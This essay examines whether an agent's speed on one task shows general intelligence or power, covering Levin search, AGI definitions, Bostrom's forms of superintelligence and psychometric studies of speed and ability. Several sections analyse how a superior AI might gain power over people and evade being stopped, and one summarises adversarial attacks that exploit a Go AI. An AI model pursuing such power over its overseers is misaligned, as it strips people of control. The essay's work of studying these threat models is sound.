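A computer can check the answers to many tasks, for instance by running a proof checker on a proof or a set of tests on a program. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that a computer can eventually solve any such task by trying every possible answer until one passes. Success with unlimited time therefore proves nothing about what a system has learned. Learning helps by reducing the time the system needs to find an answer.

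They build on a 1973 result by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A universal solver runs all possible programs, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks what they produce. If A is the best specialized program for a task, the universal solver's running time satisfies

T(universal) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T(A)

where ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. This is a remarkable guarantee, because the multiplier does not grow with the size of the problem. It is also useless in practice. If A is 100 bits long and takes one second, the guarantee is about 4 × 10²² years.

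Experience can reduce the multiplier by making useful programs shorter to describe. A mathematician who has proved a lemma can afterwards refer to it by name instead of rediscovering each step. Achille and Soatto's main result states how much time this can save:

log₂(greatest possible speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the sequence of steps that solves the new task, and D is the training data. The information they share, I(h : D), is the number of bits by which knowing D shortens the shortest description of h. Ten bits of shared information can make the search about 1,024 times faster.

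The proof is short once time is defined so that lucky guesses don't reduce it. If a system produces a successful sequence of T steps with probability p, the sequence's "proper time" is T/p, which has the same form as the average wait for a success when an agent keeps retrying. Suppose a program must find a 20-bit password. It could guess the first ten bits and search through the rest, which takes 2¹⁰ steps instead of 2²⁰. But the guess is right with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so the proper time is still 2²⁰. Learning helps by raising p. If training raises the probability of the right sequence from 2⁻³⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, it shortens the sequence's description by ten bits and divides the proper time by 2¹⁰.

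More computing time therefore reduces the need to learn. If brute force would take 2⁴⁰ steps, a system that must finish within 2¹⁰ steps needs at least 30 bits of relevant information from its training. A system allowed 2³⁰ steps needs at least 10 bits, and one allowed 2⁴⁰ needs none. Achille and Soatto call the last case the "savant" regime, and warn that larger models with more computing could get better benchmark results with less insight. They propose measuring intelligent behaviour by success rate per unit of time or computation, which raises the same dispute over dividing by resources.

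The theorem gives the minimum a system must have learned, so it does not show that large models have learned little. A system with plenty of time may also have learned a great deal. A speed-up also does not show what kind of information the system gained. Achille and Soatto note that a prompt containing an exact plan gives the greatest possible speed-up, since the system only has to carry it out. Under Chollet's definition, that system would get no credit for learning, because it received the solution in advance.

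### When the faster method depends on the problem

The value of time also depends on the task. Soatto, in *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, contrasts scientific discovery, where the relevant time may be centuries, with automated trading, where it is milliseconds. Even with an agreed value for time, one measurement may not show which of two methods is generally faster.

Suppose method A needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, and method B needs 1000n² steps. The size might be the number of switches to set or cities to visit.

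| Size n | Steps for A | Steps for B | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100,000 | A, about 98 times |
| 18 | 262,144 | 324,000 | A, about 1.2 times |
| 19 | 524,288 | 361,000 | B, about 1.5 times |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 900,000 | B, about 1,200 times |

A tester who timed both methods accurately, but only at size 10, would conclude that A was far better, while one who did so only at size 30 would conclude that B was. At a million steps a second, A takes about 36 years to solve a problem of size 50, and B takes two and a half seconds. Brute-force searches often behave like A. They can be quick on small problems, but each additional switch doubles the work.

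Running A on a computer 1,000 times as fast as B's moves the crossing point only from between sizes 18 and 19 to between sizes 29 and 30. An observer who saw only problems below the new crossing point would still think A was the better method.

Russell and Subramanian address growth of this kind with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which generalizes the way computer scientists judge algorithms by their behaviour as problems get larger. Its conclusions are somewhat less precise about any particular machine but depend less on which machine is used.

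### Hardware and the reference machine

Because universal intelligence leaves out computing time, an agent's score doesn't depend on its hardware, but it still depends on the reference machine used to measure complexity. Suppose one agent earns the full reward in environment X and nothing elsewhere, while another does the same in environment Y. If the shortest descriptions are five bits for X and eight for Y, the agents score 1/32 and 1/256. A different reference machine might have a short built-in command for Y, making the lengths eight bits for X and five for Y, which would reverse the ranking even though neither agent has changed.

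This effect is limited because any reference machine can simulate any other, and switching machines therefore changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can still be large enough to change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution.

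The anytime test also uses a reference machine to generate its environments. When the test measures time in seconds, scores depend on the hardware and the length of the test as well, so the same program can score higher on a faster chip. This is useful to someone buying a robot, who gets the program and the chip together, but it makes programs harder to compare.

Bounded optimality avoids this problem by fixing the machine, but its results may then apply only to that machine. In Russell and Subramanian's example with a four-second deadline, the two-second procedure is the best choice. On a chip twice as fast, the seven-second procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds and become the best choice. Orseau and Ring do not have to specify a processor, but they need a probability for every possible world, including the physics of the agent's own computer.

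Achille and Soatto's speed-up is less sensitive to hardware because it compares a system's time after training with its time before. A chip that halves both times leaves the ratio unchanged. But the ratio depends on how fast the system was before training, so a system that was already fast may gain little and still finish sooner than one that gained a great deal.

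## What one task can show about general power

Arguments about very capable minds seldom rely on formulas like these. More often, someone imagines a single demanding task, such as building a city on Mars, and asks who would finish it first. The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a demanding task that calls on many abilities.
2. One agent would finish it far sooner than another.
3. The faster agent is therefore more intelligent.
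4. It would therefore dominate the slower one.

The conclusion is about general power, the ability to get one's way in many kinds of situations, including against opposition. Timing two agents fairly on one task supports only a claim about that task. Step 3 extends the claim to other tasks, and step 4 extends it from ability to power.

### From one task to many

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her routes, but Beth will do better everywhere else and could even help design another town's streets. A tester who timed only the drive to Alice's usual hardware store would wrongly pick Alice as the better navigator. Yudkowsky and Soares advise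 judging generality by how much a mind can learn, though they admit nobody has a formal measure of it.

Adding a second task doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose agents A and B both complete two tasks correctly, in these times:

| | Task X | Task Y | Total | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 hour | 16 hours | 17 hours | 4 hours |
| Agent B | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

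A is four times as fast as B on task X and a quarter as fast on task Y. B has the lower total time, but the two tie on the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two times, because a fourfold lead on one task exactly cancels a fourfold lead on the other.

An employer with a known mix of work can choose between A and B. If a share w of the jobs are like X and the rest are like Y, A averages 16 − 15w hours per job and B averages four, so A is faster on average when more than 80% of the jobs are like X. Nobody knows the right mix of tasks for measuring general intelligence.

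How the tester divides the work can also change which agent wins, even if neither gets faster or slower. If the tester splits Y into two equal halves and counts them as separate tasks, A's times become 1, 8 and 8 hours, and B's become 4, 2 and 2. A's geometric mean (now a cube root) is still four hours, but B's falls to about 2.5, so B wins. If the tester splits X instead, A wins.

This is a small case of a problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think has no solution. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue that any way of listing all goals and environments and weighing them on one scale is arbitrary. Any formula that gives a system a precise level of intelligence will have a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different level. They conclude that neither one excellent result nor one bizarre failure can settle whether a system has broad ability.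 People fall for optical illusions, for example, but nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

Scott Alexander defends a looser use of the word in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that claims about rapidly growing machine intelligence only need intelligence to exist in the "normal fuzzy way" that all concepts exist. Disputes about weights matter when each agent is faster at some tasks, but a fuzzy concept is good enough when one agent is fastest at all of them. For example, if we added a third agent to the table that did X in half an hour and Y in two hours, it would beat both A and B however the tester divided and weighted the tasks.

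A result on one task can still be evidence about other tasks if abilities are correlated, as they are to some extent in both people and AI models. But a correlation found in one group may not hold for a new kind of mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this does not establish that they have human-level general intelligence.

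### When contests go in circles

Letting the agents compete directly might seem to avoid the problem of weights, since the more powerful agent is simply the one that wins. This works only if the winners form a consistent order. Suppose three agents race on three tasks, and whoever finishes first on at least two of them wins:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
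| Agent B | 2 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Agent C | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |

A beats B on the first and second tasks, B beats C on the first and third, and C beats A on the second and third. No single score can predict all three results, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Someone who saw only A's win over B might wrongly expect A to beat C as well.

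Direct opposition adds another difficulty, because an opponent can look for a specific weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The programs won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without computer help, and the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. If a sound but ordinary player can beat one of these programs, the results form a circle in which the player beats the program, the program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the player.

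This counts against step 4 in two ways. A system can be far better than any person at a task and still lose to an opponent that studies it, and beating the system doesn't show that the opponent is good at anything else.

### Choosing a task that is broad enough

One response is to choose a task so broad that no narrow system could complete it. Yudkowsky rejected chess as a measure of intelligence for similar reasons. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he pointed out that taking the opponent's queen off the board, or shooting the opponent, breaks the rules of chess but is "creative" in real life. A game with fixed rules excludes the shortcuts a resourceful mind might find.

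Yudkowsky also wanted any definition to produce sensible ratings in extreme cases. Something that can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects the energy of a star, should rate very highly, and something that could not build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to should not. He used these tasks to check definitions and did not propose timing anyone on them.

Completing a Dyson sphere would reveal a lot about an agent's general power, because it would need physics, engineering, organization and a way to deal with anyone who objected. But nobody can run the test. Someone who imagines an agent finishing in ten years has made up that number and assumed that the agent can get the materials and overcome the opposition. The imagined result is not evidence that the agent is powerful, because the person assumed that at the start.

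Even if someone could run the test, the completion time would include much more than thinking. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's pages, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast, and no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast. In general,

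overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose that finding a treatment for a disease takes four years of thinking and then six years of experiments. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast does the thinking in a day and a half but finishes after about six years. A second mind thinks at ordinary human speed but designs better experiments that take one year, so it finishes after five years, before the first. If the second mind must also wait two years for money that the first already has, it takes seven years and finishes after the first. The completion times alone don't show whether thought, experimental design or money made the difference.

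In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks that people greatly underestimate how much of scientific work isn't thinking. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Experiments on living things take time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can be faster, but only because they leave things out, and somebody must still check them against the real world. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably but doesn't expect instant discoveries.

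Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, but they expect better thinking to remove much of the waiting by extracting more from existing data, finding quicker tests and running many tests at once. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the eclipse observations that made the theory famous.

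The disagreement is therefore about how much of the experimental time a better mind could save. Useful data on Mercury's orbit already existed, but nobody could get the collider's data by thinking. The time saved probably differs a great deal between tasks, which is a reason not to infer a general level of intelligence from how long one task takes.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ways in which a mind could far surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's 2014 summary of a chapter in his book *Superintelligence*, describes them like this:

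- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster at the work they can do.

These forms have different advantages. Someone who thought and acted ten times as fast would find a fact online ten times sooner, but hiring ten people to search would save much less time. Adding minds also adds time spent communicating. Phil Goetz, commenting on the summary, estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by a similar factor. He blamed the way science is organized. Other readers thought earlier scientists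 had made the easier discoveries, and neither side had evidence that could settle the question.

A single completion time often doesn't show whether an AI system has improved in speed or in quality. If a new system does in one hour what its predecessor did in ten, it may be running on faster chips, and every task limited by computing should then take about a tenth as long. Or it may have found a better method, which could leave most completion times unchanged but make a previously hopeless task possible. Testing several tasks would help to distinguish these explanations.

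Bostrom argues that the difference matters less in the long run. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by creating other systems. The three forms of superintelligence have different direct reaches, but he thinks their indirect reaches are the same because each could eventually produce the others. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person's could do 1,000 years of thinking in one year, and might use that time to design a better kind of mind. A quality superintelligence might design faster computers.

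If Bostrom is right, superiority of any one of these kinds could eventually lead to the rest, which would make step 4 much more plausible. But his claim concerns systems that already have very broad abilities, unlike a chess program, which would still only play chess if it ran 1,000 times faster. The claim also doesn't specify how long this would take, which matters in a conflict because a rival may act before the system has built anything.

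### Replacing one task with most tasks

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed a way to avoid depending on one task. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has a time limit of t. The AI system has no time limit, because Ngo expects that the hard part will usually be doing the task at all, rather than doing it quickly.

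A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognizing objects or answering trivia questions quickly. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people longer, but he argued that people can almost always break them into smaller parts. One reader objected that learning a profession such as surgery from scratch also takes longer than a year and may be harder to divide.

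Ngo defined a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t, to cover systems more capable than any individual. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. Another reader noted that eight billion people cannot practically collaborate on one task, so nobody could measure this directly.

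The definition requires much broader evidence than a single race, but "most" is a loose requirement. With a list of 100 tasks, a system could qualify by beating 51% of the experts on 51 tasks while failing completely at the other 49. Adding tasks similar to those it does well could turn a failure into a pass. A reader asked how to classify a system that matches experts given one second on some tasks and experts given one day on others. Another answered that the definition depends only on whether the system beats experts on most tasks, but suggested that choosing the list would require a clear procedure.

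Steven Byrnes, replying to Ngo, doubted that time captures what makes a task hard for AI. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but that doesn't count the years he spent building up the intuitions he used. Byrnes wrote that if GPT-4, then a leading model, could not answer such a question in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in 1,000 years.

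Ngo replied that choosing questions around one expert's private knowledge was unfair. Byrnes then suggested asking Witten to think of a question that no AI could answer, since people can choose which areas to explore. Ngo answered that an AI could set a question that no person could answer in one second. Byrnes thought the one-second limit was cheating, but Ngo considered it essential because his framework compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a fixed amount.

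In his reply, Ngo defends the definition, but one-second tasks still vary in difficulty. Ngo counts Witten's question as one unusual task among many, while Byrnes sees it as a sign of an ability that matters far beyond that question, and so gives more weight to a failure on it.

Byrnes made a similar point about longer tasks. He expected AI to summarize a 10,000-page book fairly soon, although this would take a person a month. But he thought a month of original research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, was "forever beyond" large language models without new kinds of algorithm. The researcher has to build new concepts during that month, while much of the summary can be divided up. Ngo replied that an expert's month-long summary would also explore a rich set of ideas, so AI would take longer to match its quality than Byrnes expected. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable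 of all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that the gaps between them would be shorter than people would expect without his framework.

### From intelligence to power

Even a fair ranking across most tasks would leave step 4 unproved. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel disputes this step in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He starts from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, he notes that "the physicists are not running the world," so the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

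Patel thinks games such as Go give a mistaken picture of power because they reward only strategic reasoning, while power in real life depends largely on having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, even though Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

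His examples show that the most intelligent person need not be the most powerful, but not that intelligence matters little. A reader of Patel's original post asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. World leaders may all be fairly intelligent and differ mainly in ambition, charisma and luck. Comparing them would then hide the effect of intelligence, much as comparing professional basketball players hides the advantage of being tall.

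*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a middle position. It distinguishes "keyholder" power, which depends on institutions that recognize a particular person, from the ability to gain power nobody has granted. A billionaire can move money because a bank accepts her signature. A much cleverer stranger cannot, but intelligence helps the stranger find a way around that restriction. The essay also suggests that power usually grows roughly in proportion to the power someone already has.

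A more capable newcomer can take decades to catch up with an organization that has a large head start. Suppose an established organization has a million units of resources and grows by 5% a year, while a more capable newcomer has one unit and grows by 50% a year. The newcomer needs almost 39 years to catch up. If it starts with 10,000 units, it needs about 13 years. The newcomer is equally capable in both cases, but its rivals have three times as long to respond when it starts with one unit.

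Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in outcome. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that critics who expect diminishing returns to keep AI weak ignore this effect. For example, a player with a 55% chance of winning each independent game has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games, and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. But the player loses most of the advantage of a long contest if the opponent can refuse to play, change the rules or shut the player down after the tenth game.

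In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares agree with critics that intelligence is not a single number and that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into power. But they deny that this protects people. Animal intelligence isn't a single number either, yet humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

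This is a good reply to the claim that machines can surpass people only if intelligence has one scale. One side can win with a different mix of strengths, as long as it is better at what the conflict requires. It's less clear how far the chimpanzee comparison carries over to machines. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* points out that chimpanzees had no banks, laws or passwords to protect them, since keyholder power hardly existed before humans created it. Humans also lacked the technologies that now give them such an advantage for most of their history, and accumulated them over many generations. The comparison makes a large gap in power believable, but it doesn't show how quickly a gap in ability would produce one.

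An AI system might avoid some limits that hold back a clever person. One reader of Patel imagined thousands of cooperating copies that combined a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Such a group would need less outside help, but it would still need computers, electricity and access to the physical world, all of which others may control.

### What would make the inference sound

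The argument could support its conclusion with stronger premises:

1. Under matching conditions, one agent does better than another on a wide range of tasks that testers chose in advance, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Its lead survives any reasonable way of weighing and dividing those tasks.
3. The lead also holds against opponents who study the agent and search for its weaknesses.
4. The agent can obtain the money, materials, access and cooperation that it needs, or can manage without them.
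5. It can do all this before others stop it or catch up.

The first two premises support the claim that the agent is more intelligent, and the other three connect that claim to power. None of them requires an exact number for intelligence, and only the last depends directly on how long anything takes. Each would also need different evidence. For example, a set of timed programming tasks could support the first premise for programming but would provide almost no evidence about the fourth.

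A single task, such as gaining control of a country against determined resistance, could satisfy all five premises. Actually finishing such a task, rather than imagining an agent doing so, would demonstrate power directly, so nobody would need to infer it from intelligence or speed.

A single task might also be enough if success at it leads to other abilities. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI developers don't need to automate everything, "just AI research". Robots and laboratory biology may be difficult, but an AI researcher's job is entirely virtual, and automated researchers could then create systems with the missing abilities. This argument is much stronger than an inference from an imagined race, because it doesn't require success at the task to be a measure of abilities the system already has.

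Whether research alone can lead to general power depends on what it can produce. If systems can learn to run a company or cure a disease from existing data and simulations, research inside a data centre may be enough. If they need years of practice with customers or patients, the abilities that matter for general power may arrive slowly even if the research is very fast.

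## Speed and ability in tests of people

Inferring someone's wider abilities from one fast result is safer if speed and ability are usually correlated. Psychologists have measured both for more than a century. They have found a moderate correlation on very simple tasks, but on hard problems it can disappear or reverse.

### Speed tests and power tests

In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926), Edward Thorndike and colleagues distinguished speed, or how quickly someone solves problems, from level, or how hard a problem they can solve. In 1950, the psychologist Harold Gulliksen defined a kind of test for each. As van der Linden (2009) explains in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, a pure speed test has unlimited questions, all easy enough for everyone to answer correctly. The tester either times a fixed number of questions or counts how many a person finishes in a fixed time.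 A pure power test has a fixed number of questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, and the tester counts the correct answers.

Real tests are mixtures of speed tests and power tests. Even able people sometimes get easy questions wrong, and it isn't clear how a speed test should treat the time spent on a wrong answer. On a power test, two people with the same number of correct answers get the same score, even if one took half as long. Under an early theory described in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, the quicker person would be more intelligent. But the first modern intelligence tests put little weight on speed. Speed became more important in the mid-1910s, when the US Army began testing recruits in groups. This was arguably because time limits were efficient rather than because of any theory.

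In 1945, Davidson and Carroll separated speed from level by having students switch to a different coloured pencil after a set time and then continue until they finished. Each test gave three scores: correct answers before the switch, correct answers overall, and total time. According to the review *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016), the overall score and the total time reflected separate abilities, and the score at the switch was related to both. An ordinary exam with a time limit therefore measures a mix of speed and level.

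The same review describes a 1979 study by David Lohman, who gave people puzzles about rotating and combining shapes. Their speed on simple puzzles was unrelated to their chance of solving complex ones of the same type. In a later experiment, people memorized pairs of common words. A separate test of verbal speed predicted how many they remembered when they had half a second to study each pair, but not when they had longer.

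The effect of a time limit depends on how tight it is. Students given 50% more time per question on trial sections of the SAT, a US university entrance test, did hardly any better. But when Wilhelm and Schulze compared reasoning tests with a strict limit and with one 2.5 times as long, the average number of correct answers differed by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which is a very large effect.

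### Trading accuracy for speed

Most people can work faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. A slow answer may therefore come from someone who thinks slowly or from someone who is being careful.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy concerns a single person working at different speeds. Van der Linden stresses that researchers can only demonstrate it by making the same person speed up or slow down. Comparing quick people with slow people doesn't work, because they may also differ in ability. A strong student can be faster and more accurate than a weak one, even though both would make more mistakes if they rushed.

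Lohman measured the trade-off by giving people mental rotation problems with different deadlines. Accuracy was no better than guessing at very short deadlines, then rose and eventually levelled off. Ignoring lucky guesses, a curve of this kind can have the form

chance of success = highest accuracy × (1 − e^(−rate × (time − start)))

Suppose Dana and Evan both need two seconds before they have any chance of answering a question correctly. Dana's accuracy then rises towards 95% at a rate of 0.1 per second, and Evan's rises towards 70% at a rate of 0.3. With five seconds per question, Evan solves 42% and Dana 25%. With 30 seconds, Dana solves 89% and Evan 70%. The ranking changes at about 15 seconds, so who looks more able depends on the deadline the tester chooses. In Lohman's study, people of low ability levelled off at a lower accuracy, particularly on complex problems, so extra time would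 not have let them catch up.

Time pressure also affects people who have enough time. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) studied Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Even when the limit left everyone enough time to work at leisure, people sped up from the first question, more than they needed to. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. Accuracy fell even after Gonthier controlled for the time people spent on each question, which suggests that they also reasoned less well. Gonthier quotes an older argument that it would make no sense to test how high people can jump under a time limit while making them start with the lowest bar.

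### Measuring speed and ability separately

A fair comparison of speed has to allow for how much work each question requires. Van der Linden gives the example of one person who adds two three-digit numbers in nine seconds and another who adds the same numbers plus two more in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but may well be the faster worker, because they had more numbers to add.

Van der Linden therefore defines speed as the amount of work divided by the time it takes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

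log(response time) = time demand of the question − speed of the person + noise

The noise is random variation in how long a person takes from one occasion to the next. Suppose a question typically takes 60 seconds for a person whose speed is zero on this scale. Its time demand is the natural logarithm of 60, or 4.09. A person with a speed of 0.69 typically needs e^(4.09 − 0.69), or 30 seconds. Each further 0.69 of speed halves the time.

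A separate formula, from item response theory, gives the chance of a correct answer. It uses the person's ability, the question's difficulty, how well the question distinguishes between people of different ability, and the chance of guessing correctly. Only the formula for response time includes speed, and it does not include ability.

The model then describes how speed and ability vary together among people, and how time demand and difficulty vary together among questions. It expresses each relationship as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that the two quantities tend to rise together, a negative one means that one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero means that neither tendency exists. Researchers do not assume these correlations in advance but estimate them from the answers and times. Van der Linden lists results from several tests:

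| Test | Speed and ability of people | Time demand and difficulty of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed forces | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| US accountancy examination | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, business school admissions | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Knowledge of the natural world | −0.65 | not estimated |

More able people tended to work faster on the accountancy examination and the Dutch test, but slower on the business school test and much slower on the natural world test. On the armed forces' arithmetic test, speed was almost unrelated to ability. Van der Linden suggests that able people manage their time better, hurrying when the limit is tight and slowing down when there is plenty of time. This is plausible, but the tests also differ in subject and in who took them, so the time limits may not be the whole explanation.

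The last column shows that harder questions usually took people longer, but on the business school test they tended to take less time. Human time is therefore not always a reliable scale of difficulty. Van der Linden's sums show how a task can take longer without being much harder, since anyone who can add three-digit numbers should find the longer sum hardly any more difficult.

The model assumes that each person works at a steady speed throughout the test. This was nearly true on the accountancy examination, where people took longer over the first few questions, but by at most 1.3 seconds on average, compared with almost a minute for a typical question. The model measures ability only at the speed a person chose. If someone would have done better by working more slowly, an ordinary test cannot show by how much.

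### Reaction time and intelligence

Reaction-time tests use tasks so easy that people rarely get them wrong. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) analysed results from 2,196 people in the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 and 69. In the simple test, people pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice test, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen. They also took a ten-minute intelligence test of 65 verbal and numerical questions.

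People with quicker reactions tended to score higher. The correlation between reaction time and test score ranged from −0.27 to −0.32 for simple reactions and from −0.44 to −0.53 for four-choice reactions, and it grew stronger with age. In 2001, Deary, Der and Ford had found almost the same correlations, −0.31 for simple reactions and −0.49 for four-choice reactions, in 900 people from the oldest group, tested at about age 56.

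These correlations are substantial for such trivial tasks, but they are weak evidence about any one person. If scores and times follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.49 means that the quicker of two randomly chosen people has the higher test score about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if speed and score were unrelated.

Simple reaction times are also less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.67 between sessions, compared with 0.92 for four-choice times. This makes their link with intelligence look weaker than it is, but explains only part of the difference between the two tests. At age 50, roughly adjusting for repeatability changes the correlation with intelligence from −0.30 to −0.37 for simple times and from −0.47 to −0.49 for four-choice times.

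*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that more intelligent people tended to be mentally faster. For some measures, the link tended to be stronger when the speed task was more complex. Der and Deary report that the average correlation between intelligence and reaction time in this review was −0.26, with individual samples ranging from −0.65 to 0.06. Much of that spread could be chance, because half of the adult samples had 73 people or fewer.

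The time limit on many intelligence tests can exaggerate the link between speed and intelligence, since quick people get through more questions. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, tested 200 people on timed reasoning and on a reaction task with one, two or four possible positions. Reasoning and reaction time correlated at −0.42, and slightly less strongly once the researchers removed the estimated effect of the time limit. After this correction, people's basic speed was unrelated to reasoning, and only the part of their reaction time that grew with the number of positions was still related to it. This suggests that reaction time is linked to reasoning because it reflects how well people handle complexity, even in a task lasting half a second.

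### When slower people do better

On harder tasks, people differ in whether they succeed as well as in how long they take. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) studied 1,020 adults in Germany who worked on a computer with no overall time limit. One reading task was to find the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules. One problem-solving task was to search job websites and bookmark those that did not require registration or a fee.

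Taking longer went with fewer correct answers in reading (an estimated effect of −0.61) and more correct answers in problem solving (+0.56). Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how automatic the work is. Practised readers recognize words without effort, so taking a long time often indicates difficulty. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires planning and checking, and people who hurry may skip steps.

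Difficulty and skill changed the results within each subject. The effect was −1.90 for a strong reader on an easy text and +0.55 for a weak reader on a hard text. In an earlier study of reasoning with figures, which Goldhammer and colleagues cite, Neubauer (1990) found no correlation between average time and score on the whole test. Higher scorers were faster on the easy problems but slower on the hard ones, and the two patterns cancelled out.

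These results don't establish that slowing down makes people more accurate, because the participants chose their own pace. Those who took longer may have been more motivated, for example.

*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) found the same reversal among 1,176 people. Those with higher general intelligence did better on two simple tests of mental speed, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25. But on a test of 24 increasingly hard pattern puzzles with no time limit, people who solved more puzzles took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72.

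Part of this is because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reached harder puzzles, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. High scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other 16. The comparison included only correct answers, so some of the difference may still come from low scorers who guessed quickly and happened to be right. Even so, a tester who timed people only on the easy puzzles would have wrongly expected high scorers to be faster on the hard ones too.

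Schirner and colleagues argue that this challenges the idea that intelligence comes from a faster brain. They add that people who train to process information faster don't improve on tasks they haven't practised. Mashburn et al. (2023) suggest that attention explains differences in intelligence more fundamentally than speed does.

### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and pattern puzzles. Psychologists summarize this tendency as the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. To estimate it, they give many people a varied set of tests, calculate how the scores correlate, and look for a single underlying score that accounts for as much of the overlap as possible. According to Deary (2002), *g* typically accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. The rest comes from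 chance and from narrower abilities, so people can still be much better at some things than at others.

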